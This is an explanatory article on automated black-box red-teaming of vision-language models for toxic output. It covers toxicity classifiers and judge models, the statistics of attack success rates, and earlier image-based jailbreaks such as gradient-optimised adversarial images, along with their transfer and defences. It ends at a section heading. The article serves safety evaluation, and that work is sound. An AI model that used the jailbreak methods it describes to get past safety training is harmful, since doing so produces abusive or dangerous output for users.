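# Black-box automated red-teaming of vision-language models for toxic output

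## What does it mean to red-team a vision-language model for toxic output?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chat assistants that accept a photograph along with a question run on such models. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others do. It began in military war games, where one team played the enemy, and spread to computer security and then to AI, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*.

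Red-teaming a VLM for toxic output means sending it many pairs of images and text and counting how often it responds with toxic content, such as insults, threats or obscenity. In automated red teaming, software writes the pairs and scores the responses. In black-box red teaming, the tester works only with the model's inputs and outputs.

### How an image gets into a language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it converts into vectors (lists of numbers). A VLM must also turn pixels into vectors of the same kind. LLaVA, an open VLM introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has a simple method for this, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 is a common test subject in this field. In LLaVA, a vision encoder called CLIP converts the image X into features Z = g(X). A learned matrix W then projects those features into a sequence of vectors H = W·Z, each with as many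 dimensions as the language model's own word vectors. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the result as extra prefix tokens, which means the language model processes the picture like a run of odd words placed before the user's text.

Developers usually start from a language model that already has safety training, meaning it was trained, mostly on text alone, to refuse harmful requests. They then attach the encoder and train the projection on pairs of images and captions, which does not teach the model what to refuse. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the language model's refusals, a problem that Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) discuss in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*. The literature calls the combined effect safety degradation. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) uses the term for cases where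 a safety-trained language model answers harmful text when any image accompanies it.

The effect was large on older models. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, paired each of 1,110 malicious questions with a harmless picture that the model did not need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the questions as plain text and to 61.53% with the pictures. The rate was still 56.87% with a blank image, so the content of the pictures can explain very little of the increase. The model's internal vectors for inputs with an image clustered apart from those for text alone, and subtracting that shift reduced the unsafe rate to 3.15%. This is decent evidence that the shift caused the failures, at least on this dataset. On a second dataset, made up of jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get past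 safety training), the unsafe rate rose much less, from 12.73% without an image to 21.52% with one.

Newer models have mostly lost the blank-image weakness. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent VLMs with openly harmful requests and varied the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, refused 97.8% of the requests with no image, 97.0% with a blank one and 96.8% with a harmful one. Refusal was less reliable when the harm was in the picture and the text was neutral. When asked only to list the steps of the activity in the image, the ten models refused between 10% and 93% of the time for harmful images, and between 62% and 100% when the image contained the harmful request as written words. Some of the harmful photographs may not make the activity clear, so an answer is not necessarily a failure. Still, the pattern suggests that refusal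 depends mainly on text, and a search of the models' neurons supports this. The researchers found about 88 neurons per model that drive refusal of harmful text, but at most nine that do so for images. When they held the text neurons at values typical of safe queries, refusal fell by 9 to 33 percentage points.

VLMs mostly misjudge unsafe situations for reasons other than failing to see the relevant detail. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built 60 pairs of pictures that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red, and asked three VLMs whether a request was safe given the picture. A model judged the unsafe version safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of them it correctly answered a separate question about the detail that made the situation unsafe. The study covers everyday physical hazards with a yes-or-no verdict,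 so it bears only indirectly on insults and slurs.

### Toxic continuation and harmful compliance

Most studies take their definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores online comments. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition is about tone, but studies of VLM safety also use a quite different idea of harm and often put the two under one heading.

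In a *toxic continuation* test, the model gets the start of a sentence and has to complete it. A toxicity classifier, a small model that rates text from 0 to 1 on attributes such as insult and threat, then scores the completion. The model passes if the completion is mild, so it does not have to refuse.

In a *harmful compliance* test, the model gets a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a crime, and fails if it complies. The scorer is usually a judge model, a large language model instructed to grade answers for harmfulness.

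A polite, well-organised guide to forging a signature fails the compliance test but would score close to zero for toxicity, while a crude insult that completes a half-finished sentence scores high for toxicity but helps nobody commit a crime. A model's failure rate on one task is therefore weak evidence about its rate on the other. The experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues all measured compliance or refusal. Their explanation plausibly applies to toxic continuation too, but the experiments did not test this.

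Wang and Ma (2026), in *RedDiffuser*, argue that the field has focused too heavily on compliance. Real inputs are often fragments of other people's toxic text, and a model that refuses every explicit request may still amplify the toxicity in those fragments. That seems right, but the sentences used in continuation tests are often already toxic, and language models tend to continue in the register of the prompt. *GLaM* (2021), which describes an older language model of that name, found that the toxicity of continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts. A toxic continuation is therefore some evidence about the model, but a good part of the toxicity comes from the prompt. This makes a text-only baseline (the same test without an image) essential when testing a VLM.

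### Where the test material and the method came from

The standard source of half-sentences is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which collected English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them for toxicity with the Perspective API. It drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale, because a random sample would contain few toxic ones. It cut each sentence in two and kept the first half as the prompt. The dataset has 21,744 toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5) and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

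The models of that time did badly. Over 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five unmodified models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. For 327 of these, the detoxified versions that the researchers added all did so too.

VLM studies usually use a "challenging" subset rather than the full corpus. Wang and Ma report 1,199 prompts in this subset, slightly fewer than the 1,225 in the original paper. Because these prompts were deliberately chosen to be difficult, the toxicity rate on them doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a toxic answer.

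Red teaming of language models at first relied on people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from human red-teaming of models at the AI company Anthropic. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the process. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Of the half a million questions written without examples to imitate, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

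They then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew out. The rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word because the model had learned to exploit one weakness repeatedly. Later pipelines that feed scores back to a generator face the same risk, so a high rate may reflect many different faults or a single fault counted many times.

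### What a black-box tester can and cannot do

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activations and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Grey-box access lies between the two and may include individual token probabilities.

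A black-box tester can run fixed test sets, write attacks by hand, and search by trial and error, keeping whatever raises the score. The tester can also build inputs on a surrogate, an open model whose internals are available, and try them on the target. The tester cannot run gradient search on the target itself or fine-tune it to see what it would output without its refusals. A method is black-box if it uses only the target's inputs and outputs, even if the model's owner has published the weights. For example, Wang and Ma's method uses only the answers of its main target, LLaVA-1.5-7B, although anyone can download that model's weights.

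With black-box access, testers can easily repeat a query and run a test built for one model unchanged on the next, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes in a discussion of AI auditing. They also observe the system as users meet it, but they can't see what causes its behavior. If a commercial service declines to answer, the model may have refused, or a guardrail (a separate filter on inputs or outputs) may have intervened, and the two can look identical from outside. Casper and colleagues also warn that results depend on which inputs the tester thought of, and that black-box methods are unreliable for finding unusual failures. A low toxicity rate therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that this search, with this many tries, found little toxic output.

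Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often have only black-box access and days rather than weeks for the work. They write about dangerous capabilities, but toxicity testers use the same interfaces. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues find three standards of access in the code and match black-box access to the lowest.

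### The pipeline, with a harmless example

Most automated systems in this field are versions of one loop with five parts. An invented case with invented scores shows how it runs:

1. **Seed text.** The tester picks a half-sentence: "The café had run out of scones, and the man at the counter said that".
2. **Prompt generator.** A language model, the attacker model, writes a description of a picture to go with it, say a customer smiling at an empty cake stand. An image generator draws the picture.
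3. **Target model.** The VLM under test receives the picture and the half-sentence and completes it. The man says that he will come back tomorrow.
4. **Scorer.** A toxicity classifier gives the completion 0.02.
5. **Feedback.** The score goes back to the attacker model, which tries a different picture: the customer is scowling and there is a queue behind him.

This time the man says that the place is a joke and so is the waiter, and the classifier gives 0.35. The system keeps the second picture and tries a third, which scores 0.20, and the search ends. With a threshold of 0.5, this seed does not count as a failure, although the loop made the answer much ruder. The tester repeats the process for every seed, and the toxicity rate is the share of final answers above the threshold.

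The first stage of Wang and Ma's system follows this outline closely. Gemini-1.5-Pro describes the pictures, Stable Diffusion draws them, LLaVA-1.5-7B continues the sentence and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result. The search stops at the first new picture that fails to raise the score. Other systems let the attacker model rewrite the text as well, or use the scores to retrain the generator. They also differ in query budget, the number of tries per test case. This matters a great deal when comparing their rates, because a search with more tries will find more toxic output even if its method is no better.

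### Who runs these tests, and why they want a rate

Academic groups publish most of the methods. Developers run their own tests before a release, usually on private prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for example, reports the result of an automated "Image to Text Safety" evaluation as a change of −2.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. This helps a company compare two versions, but an outsider cannot tell from it how often either model fails. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, stress how much such private choices matter, because whoever picks the prompts, categories and metric largely decides what counts as harm.

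A single toxic answer is useful because it proves that the failure can happen and gives developers something to fix. But language models produce their answers partly at random, so nearly any model will produce something toxic given enough tries. If each answer has a probability *p* of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance. The five older models that Gehman and colleagues tested all produced text scoring above 0.5 for toxicity within a hundred attempts, without any prompt.

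*GLaM* judges that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be very problematic for applications, and a product with many users would produce many of them at that rate. Measuring the rate also lets a developer check whether a new version is less toxic than the old one, and lets a researcher check whether adding an image makes toxic output more frequent.

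## How is an answer judged toxic, and how is the rate worked out?

To work out a toxicity rate, a tester needs a rule that labels each answer toxic or not toxic. Toxic continuation tests mostly use toxicity classifiers, and harmful compliance tests mostly use judge models. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, some large enough to change a study's conclusion.

### Toxicity classifiers

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered the Perspective API for free since 2017. A tester sends it a short text, and it returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several attributes. Detoxify returns similar scores, but it is an open model that testers can download and run themselves. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. It therefore reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical review based on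 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

VLM studies usually report six attributes from each classifier, and the sets differ slightly:

| Detoxify | Perspective API |
| --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Toxicity |
| Severe toxicity | Severe toxicity |
| Identity attack | Identity attack |
| Threat | Threat |
| Obscene | Profanity |
| Insult | Sexually explicit |

Perspective also has an insult score, but these studies leave it out. An answer usually counts as toxic on an attribute if it scores above 0.5. The "Any" rate is the share of answers that score above 0.5 on at least one of the six attributes.

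How much "Any" adds to the toxicity rate depends on the classifier's set of attributes. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) measured both rates on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, before attacking it. With Detoxify, 28.0% of the answers exceeded the threshold for toxicity and 28.6% counted under "Any", so the other five attributes added almost nothing. With Perspective, the figures were 29.2% and 34.3%. The extra five points probably come from sexual or profane text that isn't hostile to anyone.

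The choice of classifier can reverse a ranking. In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared two attack images made with white-box access. The first was optimised to make derogatory sentences likely, and the second to make the model start by agreeing to a request. The second image had the higher "Any" rate under Perspective (72.0% against 67.2%), but the first had the higher rate under Detoxify (62.0% against 56.3%).

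A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object to the text, or that the text is twice as toxic as one with a score of 0.4. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half not, unlike any real collection of text. The 0.5 threshold is therefore a convention. Other studies use 0.7, and many don't report their threshold. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so an insult later in a long answer doesn't affect the score.

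### Judge models

A judge model reads the request and the answer, then grades how harmful the answer is. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the judge and gives it the original request, the target's answer, a list of prohibited activities and criteria for grades from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as a success for the attacker. An answer gets a 5 only if it is harmful and fully does what the attacker wanted.

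They call this grade a "toxic score", which is easy to confuse with Detoxify's output. The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a user shows a VLM a photograph of a parking permit and asks how to fake one. The model answers, "No. Only an idiot would try that, and I don't help idiots."

| Scorer | Invented score | Rule | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | Toxicity 0.95, insult 0.92, the other four below 0.3 | Any attribute above 0.5 | Toxic |
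| Judge model | 1 out of 5 | 4 or more | Attack failed |

A model that always answered like this would have a toxicity rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero.

A toxicity classifier can also make the reverse mistake and pass an answer that gives harmful help. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier called ToxiGuardrail on 1,040 answers to harmful requests, 48 of which a human annotator had marked as successful attacks. The classifier flagged three other answers but missed all 48, because harmful instructions rarely contain toxic wording.

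### The standard error of a rate

If *x* of *n* answers are toxic, the toxicity rate is *p* = *x*/*n*. Another *n* prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate. The standard error estimates the size of that variation:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Wang and Ma's main test set has 132 prompts, so a rate of 60% has a standard error of √(0.24/132) = 0.043, or about 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 52% to 68%. With 1,199 prompts, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues tested their two attack images on about 1,225 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversed ranking.

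The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. If a study measured two rates near 60% on separate sets of 132 prompts, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

Running both conditions on the same prompts allows a more sensitive test. Suppose adding an image turns 20 mild answers toxic and 8 toxic answers mild, while the other 104 verdicts stay the same. The rate rises by 12/132, or 9 percentage points, with a standard error of only about 4 points. McNemar's test, which Wan and colleagues use to compare attacks, requires the two counts of changed verdicts, so readers can't run it from a table that gives only the two rates.

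The standard error reflects random variation in the choice of prompts and in the model's output, but not error from the scorer's mistakes, which a larger test set does not reduce.

### One try or the best of many

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that count as successes under a study's own rule. A one-shot ASR allows one answer per case. A best-of-*k* ASR counts a case as a success if any of *k* answers succeeds. If tries are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 10% chance per try therefore becomes about 65% over ten tries, even though the attack itself is no better.

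In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. A new attack on Llama 2, an older language model, had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for another attack. But the new attack's result could be picked from 392 answers per request, while the other attack had only one answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time.

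They also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent Llama-2-7B plain harmful requests with no attack, drew 50 answers to each at a setting that makes output more random, and counted a request as a success if any of its answers succeeded. The ASR was 83%, while the best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation of the same model reached 88% with a similar number of tries. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, so the 5-point gap means little. Still, a new attack reported with a best-of-*k* rate should have to beat plain repetition, and many of those 17 would not have.

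An average over prompts isn't enough to convert one published rate into another with the formula. Over ten tries, a one-shot rate of 10% rises to 65% if every prompt has a 10% chance of success, but stays at 10% if one prompt in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at most settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as they made the output more random, because more prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

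In automated red-teaming, Zhao and colleagues allow up to ten queries per request and stop at the first success. When a system uses earlier results to choose its next attempt, the attempts are not independent, so the formula only indicates what blind repetition would achieve.

### Where toxicity classifiers go wrong

Classifiers react strongly to particular words and get little or no context. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences in which a speaker named his sexual orientation scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues collect later evidence that Perspective too often flags African-American English, posts by LGBTQIA+ people and reclaimed slurs. It also mislabels counterspeech, in which a writer may repeat an abusive phrase to object to it. Jigsaw never documented who labelled its training data, so outsiders can measure these biases but can't trace their cause.

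Perspective also often fails to detect hate that depends on background knowledge and contains no obvious insult. Its performance varies between languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model may therefore have a low toxicity rate in Hindi only because Perspective fails to detect toxic Hindi.

A moderation tool can wrongly flag a refusal as toxic when the refusal repeats words from the prompt, and this error matters particularly in red teaming. Wan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on answers from Llama-3-8B. It flagged 34 answers that the human annotator had not counted as successful attacks, and 32 of those contained standard refusal phrases. Most were refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. The service scored each answer without the question, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous on its own.

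The same error could be much more common in toxic continuation, because the prompt itself is often toxic. Wang and Ma print two LLaVA answers that both repeat a half-sentence containing a violent threat before continuing it. One answer adds nothing harmful, and Wang and Ma describe it as benign. But their scoring formula has no step to remove the repeated text before Detoxify scores the output, so the threat alone could push the score above 0.5.

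A text-only baseline corrects for this only if the model copies the prompt equally often with and without an image. If an image makes the model copy more often, the toxicity rate will rise even though the model has added nothing toxic of its own. Removing the copied text before scoring would solve the problem.

### How often judge models are right

Judge models can use context, but their accuracy on contested answers is poor. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human annotators graded 6,642 answers that four open language models gave to harmful requests, most of them under attack. An automatic judge had already flagged every one of these answers as harmful. By the paper's counts, the annotators agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The text prints 78% beside that number, but it also reports that answers became rarer at each higher grade of harm, which fits the count.)

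The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests. Moving the threshold didn't help much, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

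This result is less general than the title suggests. One judge had already flagged every answer in the test, rightly or wrongly, so the test left out the clear refusals that make up most of a normal run. But an ASR counts only flagged answers as successes, and the judges did badly on those.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming of text-only language models and found that 66 report an attack success rate. Only five papers develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. The rest mostly borrow a definition from earlier work or leave the scorer to decide what counts as harmful.

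They then ran eight scorers from this literature on the same 2,080 answers, which came from sending 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, under two attacks. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 answers to the weaker attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. All eight scorers agreed on 928 of these. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes, so the scorers disagreed on most of the answers that determine the ASR.

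The weaker attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3 according to the human labels, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation service. Llama-3 could therefore have appeared either safer or more dangerous than Llama-2, depending on which of these two scorers a study used. The HarmBench classifier missed many successful requests for misinformation, while the moderation service flagged refusals.

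The ASR also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as a success. With one judge's 1-to-5 grades, counting 3 or more as a success gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5 gave 1.3%. Another judge graded from 0 to 10, and nearly all of its scores were at the two ends, so moving its cutoff changed the ASR very little.

The stronger attack removed the model's internal tendency to refuse, which requires white-box access. All eight scorers ranked it above the weaker one, by 58 to 91 points. Even a poor scorer can therefore rank two attacks correctly when they differ greatly, but it may not when they differ by only a few points. The study used only one human annotator, whose labels the researchers treat as a reference, not as the truth, and it tested no VLMs.

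Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors on a one-shot rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Then the expected measured rate is:

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one model, the judge correctly flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the other, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The measured rates differ by 14 points although the true rates are the same.

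False positives inflate the measured rate most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 2%, using a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures would give a measured rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. A single accuracy figure for the judge is therefore not enough. A study that compares models or attacks needs the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each model or attack.

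### When one scorer steers the search and grades the result

Many automated pipelines use the same scorer to guide the search and to determine at the end whether it succeeded. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use one judge function both to stop the search and to count successes.

Using the same scorer to guide the search and to grade the final answer biases the measured rate upward. Each score reflects both the answer's real harm and the scorer's error, so a search that keeps the highest score favours answers that the scorer overrates as well as answers that are more harmful. Grading the final answer with the same scorer then repeats the error and counts it as a success.

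The formula for repeated tries shows how quickly a judge's false flags can inflate the ASR. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, and the target model never gives a harmful one. A search that stops at the first flagged answer would still produce an ASR of 18% with ten tries and 87% with a hundred.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has evidence that this happens in practice. One attack in the study makes random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 answers. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks by the automatic judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged answers that humans confirmed as harmful. They also followed several attacks as they ran and found that humans did not consistently rate later attempts as more harmful than earlier ones.

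The usual remedy is to add a second scorer that is not used in the search. Wang and Ma train with Detoxify and test with both Detoxify and Perspective. If an attack only exploits quirks of the first scorer, its advantage should shrink or vanish under the second.

The check is weaker the more errors the two scorers share. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so the two classifiers may well make some of the same errors, such as overreacting to certain words. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate scorer to select the answers lowered the ASR only modestly. But that scorer had the same kind of training as the judge, so the small drop doesn't show that the bias was small.

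Judge models share errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested each judge on the answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these answers. Agreement between several judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Human labels on a sample of the flagged answers are a much better check, and practical because the sample can be small. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, since one flagged answer is often a false alarm.

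### Does a harmful answer have to work?

A judge may also be wrong because it can't tell whether instructions are correct. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a scorer called SEAV for this purpose. It works in four stages:

1. It splits the answer into ordered steps.
2. It checks each step against web search results for accuracy and relevance.
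3. It works out which steps depend on others and whether the order respects that.
4. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak.

One test used 154 answers in which models appeared helpful but gave deliberately wrong information. Five existing scoring methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. SEAV counted 42%, which means fewer false positives, but still many. Nobody checked each answer independently, so some of the supposedly wrong information may have been right.

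SEAV is a harsher grader, but it still found 97% of the real successes among 262 answers with human labels, and 86% of its flags were correct. In another test, the researchers put the steps of harmless how-to guides in an impossible order. SEAV then rejected 61% of the guides it had previously passed, compared with 1.5% for StrongREJECT, a widely used judging method.

Wu and colleagues then used SEAV to rescore multi-step answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 22% of the successes in one benchmark, 35% in another and 51% in a third, but none in the fourth. Each sample had only 49 to 77 answers, and the rejections are disagreements with the original labels, not confirmed mistakes.

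SEAV's results also depend heavily on which model it uses as the judge. On the 154 deceptive answers, the false alarm rate was about 42% with Gemini 3 Flash and 18% with GLM-5, so it is hard to treat any one SEAV figure as the true rate of working jailbreaks.

In VLM red teaming, the correction applies to harmful compliance because a recipe can fail to work. It hardly applies to toxic continuation, since an insult doesn't depend on accurate steps. Some requests should be refused whatever the quality of the answer, and Wu and colleagues accept that SEAV would understate the risk there. Researchers should therefore choose a scorer based on whether they want to count failures to refuse or usable harmful content.

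### The end of the Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to recompute a published Perspective rate or score a new model's output with Perspective.

Results were already harder to repeat than many users knew, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, the standard set of half-sentences, with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. Two Perspective rates from different years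 may therefore differ only because the classifier changed.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a fixed reference. Researchers can study these scores or compare a new classifier with them, but they can't use them to score an answer that a VLM writes in 2027.

Detoxify is the obvious substitute for Perspective in continuation tests, since a tester can keep a copy of the exact version and rerun it years later. But it covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. Without Perspective, a study also lacks its usual second scorer. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

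Commercial judge models carry a similar risk. For instance, OpenAI's moderation service has a single "latest" name, and OpenAI may change the model it refers to. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by naming a dated version of GPT-4.1, so others can use the same judge as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

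## How did the earlier image-based jailbreaks work?

Most early image-based jailbreaks of VLMs date from 2023 and 2024. Some use gradients to adjust an image's pixels. Others move the harmful words from the text into the picture, or split a request between harmless text and a disguised image. The models in these studies, such as MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, are now old, so the reported success rates don't describe current models. Researchers still build on the methods and use them as baselines for newer systems.

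### Images optimised with gradients

Researchers had known for about a decade that small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used the same technique to make a VLM write harmful text. They took 66 derogatory sentences, *y*₁ to *y*₆₆, and searched for an image *x* that minimises this sum:

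L(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

Here *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model writes sentence *y*ᵢ when it receives the image, so a lower sum means the sentences are more likely. With white-box access, the researchers could use the gradient of L to change each pixel in the direction that lowers the sum. They repeated this step 5,000 times. Some images started as random noise and could change freely. Others started as a photograph of a panda, and each colour value could change by at most 16, 32 or 64 on a scale of 0 to 255.

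The researchers then paired the finished images with the 1,225 challenging half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. On MiniGPT-4, the "Any" rate under Perspective rose from 34.8% with an ordinary picture to 67.2% with the strongest attack image. Identity attacks rose from 2.7% to 15.9% of answers, as expected from the 66 sentences, but profanity also nearly doubled, from 25.1% to 49.6%.

More surprisingly, the images also made MiniGPT-4 comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried 40 requests and checked the answers by hand. For requests about violence and crime, the success rate rose from 50% to between 80% and 87%, depending on the image, even though the optimisation had used only derogatory sentences. They compare the image to a learned prompt that works like a handful of examples of harmful writing, from which the model generalises.

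Running the same optimisation on 32 text tokens instead of an image gave an "Any" rate of 54.8% and took about 12 times as much computation. Text is harder to optimise because a token can't change by a small amount, though a better search method might narrow the gap.

In a 2024 white-box study, Wang and colleagues found that an image optimised on derogatory sentences often made MiniGPT-4 abusive without making it do what the user had asked. When asked for a computer virus, for example, the model ranted about humans as carriers of a virus. With an image optimised for agreement, the model could agree to the request and then write something harmless. Their attack therefore first optimises an image on the derogatory sentences, then adjusts that image together with a string of text tokens so that the model starts by agreeing to the request.

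The combined attack succeeded on 96 of 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. The derogatory image alone succeeded on 64, and 37 succeeded as plain requests. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted a success only when the answer was harmful, relevant and useful.

For the half-sentences, they used only the image. The "Any" rate reached 77.0% under Perspective and 68.7% under Detoxify, higher than either single-stage image under the same classifier. Much of this was profanity, however. Identity attacks, which most people would consider worse, appeared in only 7.3% of the answers, compared with 18.1% for the derogatory image.

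### Why these images rarely worked on other models

Without white-box access, a tester has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. Qi and colleagues had some success with images optimised on MiniGPT-4, which raised the "Any" rate on InstructBLIP, another open VLM, from 34.2% to 57.5%. On a version of LLaVA whose language model had more thorough safety training, the rate rose only from 9.2% to 17.9%, while an image optimised on that model itself reached 52.3%. These figures are for the strongest of several images, so typical transfer was weaker. Wang and colleagues also concede that their attack transfers poorly.

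Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised images to draw out harmful and useful answers, and used Claude 3 Opus to grade the results. Every image worked on the model they optimised it on, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

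The images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models differed only in some additional training data, the attack raised the judge's harmfulness score on the second model from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image optimised on eight near-copies of the target transferred strongly, but an outside tester is unlikely to have that many for a commercial model.

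By contrast, *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports strong transfer to several open models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to get transfer despite serious efforts, but they don't claim it is impossible. They also point out that Qi and colleagues showed an increase in toxicity on other models, which is less than a full jailbreak. An image could make continuations more toxic on a model that still refuses harmful requests, so transfer may be easier in tests of toxic continuation than in tests of compliance with harmful requests.

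Qi and colleagues also weakened the attack by adding noise to the image and then restoring it with an image generator. For the image without limits on its pixel changes, this defence reduced the "Any" rate from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as for an ordinary picture. It worked less well on the image with the smallest changes, where the rate fell from 53.6% to between 38% and 50%.

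### Harmful words inside the picture

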